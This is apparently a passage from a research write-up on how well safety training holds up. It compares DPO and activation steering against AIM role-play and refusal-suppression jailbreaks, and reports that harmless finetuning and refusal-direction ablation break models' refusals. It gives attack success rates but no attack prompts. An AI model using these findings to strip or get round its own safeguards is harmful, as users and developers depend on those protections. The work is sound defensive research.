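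The team then finetuned the assistants on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and having comments from the start gave no clear protection. The assistants also made worse choices in the dilemmas, but those with comments from the start still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the success rate for harmful requests back to about 2%.

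Ablating the refusal direction in the finished assistants gave a similar split between refusal and values. Refusals broke down in every model, most of all in those trained on the comments, but the models with early comments kept their advantage on values. Someone who tested only refusal would have concluded that the early comments made the models more fragile. The study did not steer the base models to see whether the lasting differences could already be detected there.

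DPO also loses some of its effect after harmless finetuning. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared it with three kinds of steering, using the same safety data for each. They attacked the models with AIM, a role-play jailbreak, and with prompts that forbid the usual ways of refusing. They then finetuned the models on general instructions and repeated the attacks, using the original steering vectors. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

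| Method | AIM: before | AIM: after | Refusal suppression: before | Refusal suppression: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| Difference of means | 40.7% | 73.9% | 29.1% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction | 40.9% | 73.5% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% |

Under AIM, the attack success rate rose more for DPO than for any other method. But the untreated models also became much easier to attack, so DPO kept 78% of its original advantage over them under AIM and 90% under refusal suppression.

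The two standard steering methods did almost nothing, even though DPO nearly eliminated successful attacks with the same data. A forecast based on steering would therefore have badly underestimated DPO's effect. On the clean Olmo model, it would have overestimated the effect, because strong steering lowered toxicity far more than DPO did. Guan and colleagues worked with three instruction-tuned models and mostly report averages, so their results can't show whether steering would rank base models correctly. The results do suggest that developers shouldn't take a weak steering result as a sign that training will fail.

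After DPO had lost much of its effect, a probe on the model's activations could still distinguish harmful answers that the model no longer refused to give. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, attacks succeeded 50% of the time on average after finetuning, and blocking the responses that the probe flagged as harmful reduced this to 4.2%.

### Why one post-training recipe isn't enough

A study that uses one post-training recipe could show that steering forecasts the results of that recipe, but experiments by Minder and colleagues suggest that the forecast might not hold for another. They post-trained the same base models on the same prompts, using either the original answers or answers that expressed the values in the pretraining comments. The model pretrained with comments from the start gained much more from the matching answers than the ordinary model did, and its advantage on the moral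 dilemmas depended on those answers. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding, because post-training has to connect the assistant to the character that the model learned in pretraining.

An ordinary steering test would probably miss that character. In pretraining, each comment came after a special marker that signalled a change of speaker. If testers have the base model continue openings from web pages, the text will mostly be in the voices of people who write web pages. Testers could put the marker before each continuation and steer the text that follows, but they would have to know that the marker mattered.

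Model size also affected the result. In models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, including comments from the start beat adding them in midtraining by only about 4 points on the dilemmas, compared with about 19 in the larger models. Developers who choose a mixture from small trial runs could therefore underestimate its effect at full scale, even if they perfectly forecast how the small assistants will behave.

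A validation study should therefore post-train every base model with at least two recipes, such as one using general preference data and one targeting toxicity, and repeat a few of the mixtures at a larger size. Comparing the resulting rankings of finished assistants would show how much a base-model score could forecast at best. If the rankings differ greatly, no single steering score can predict both.
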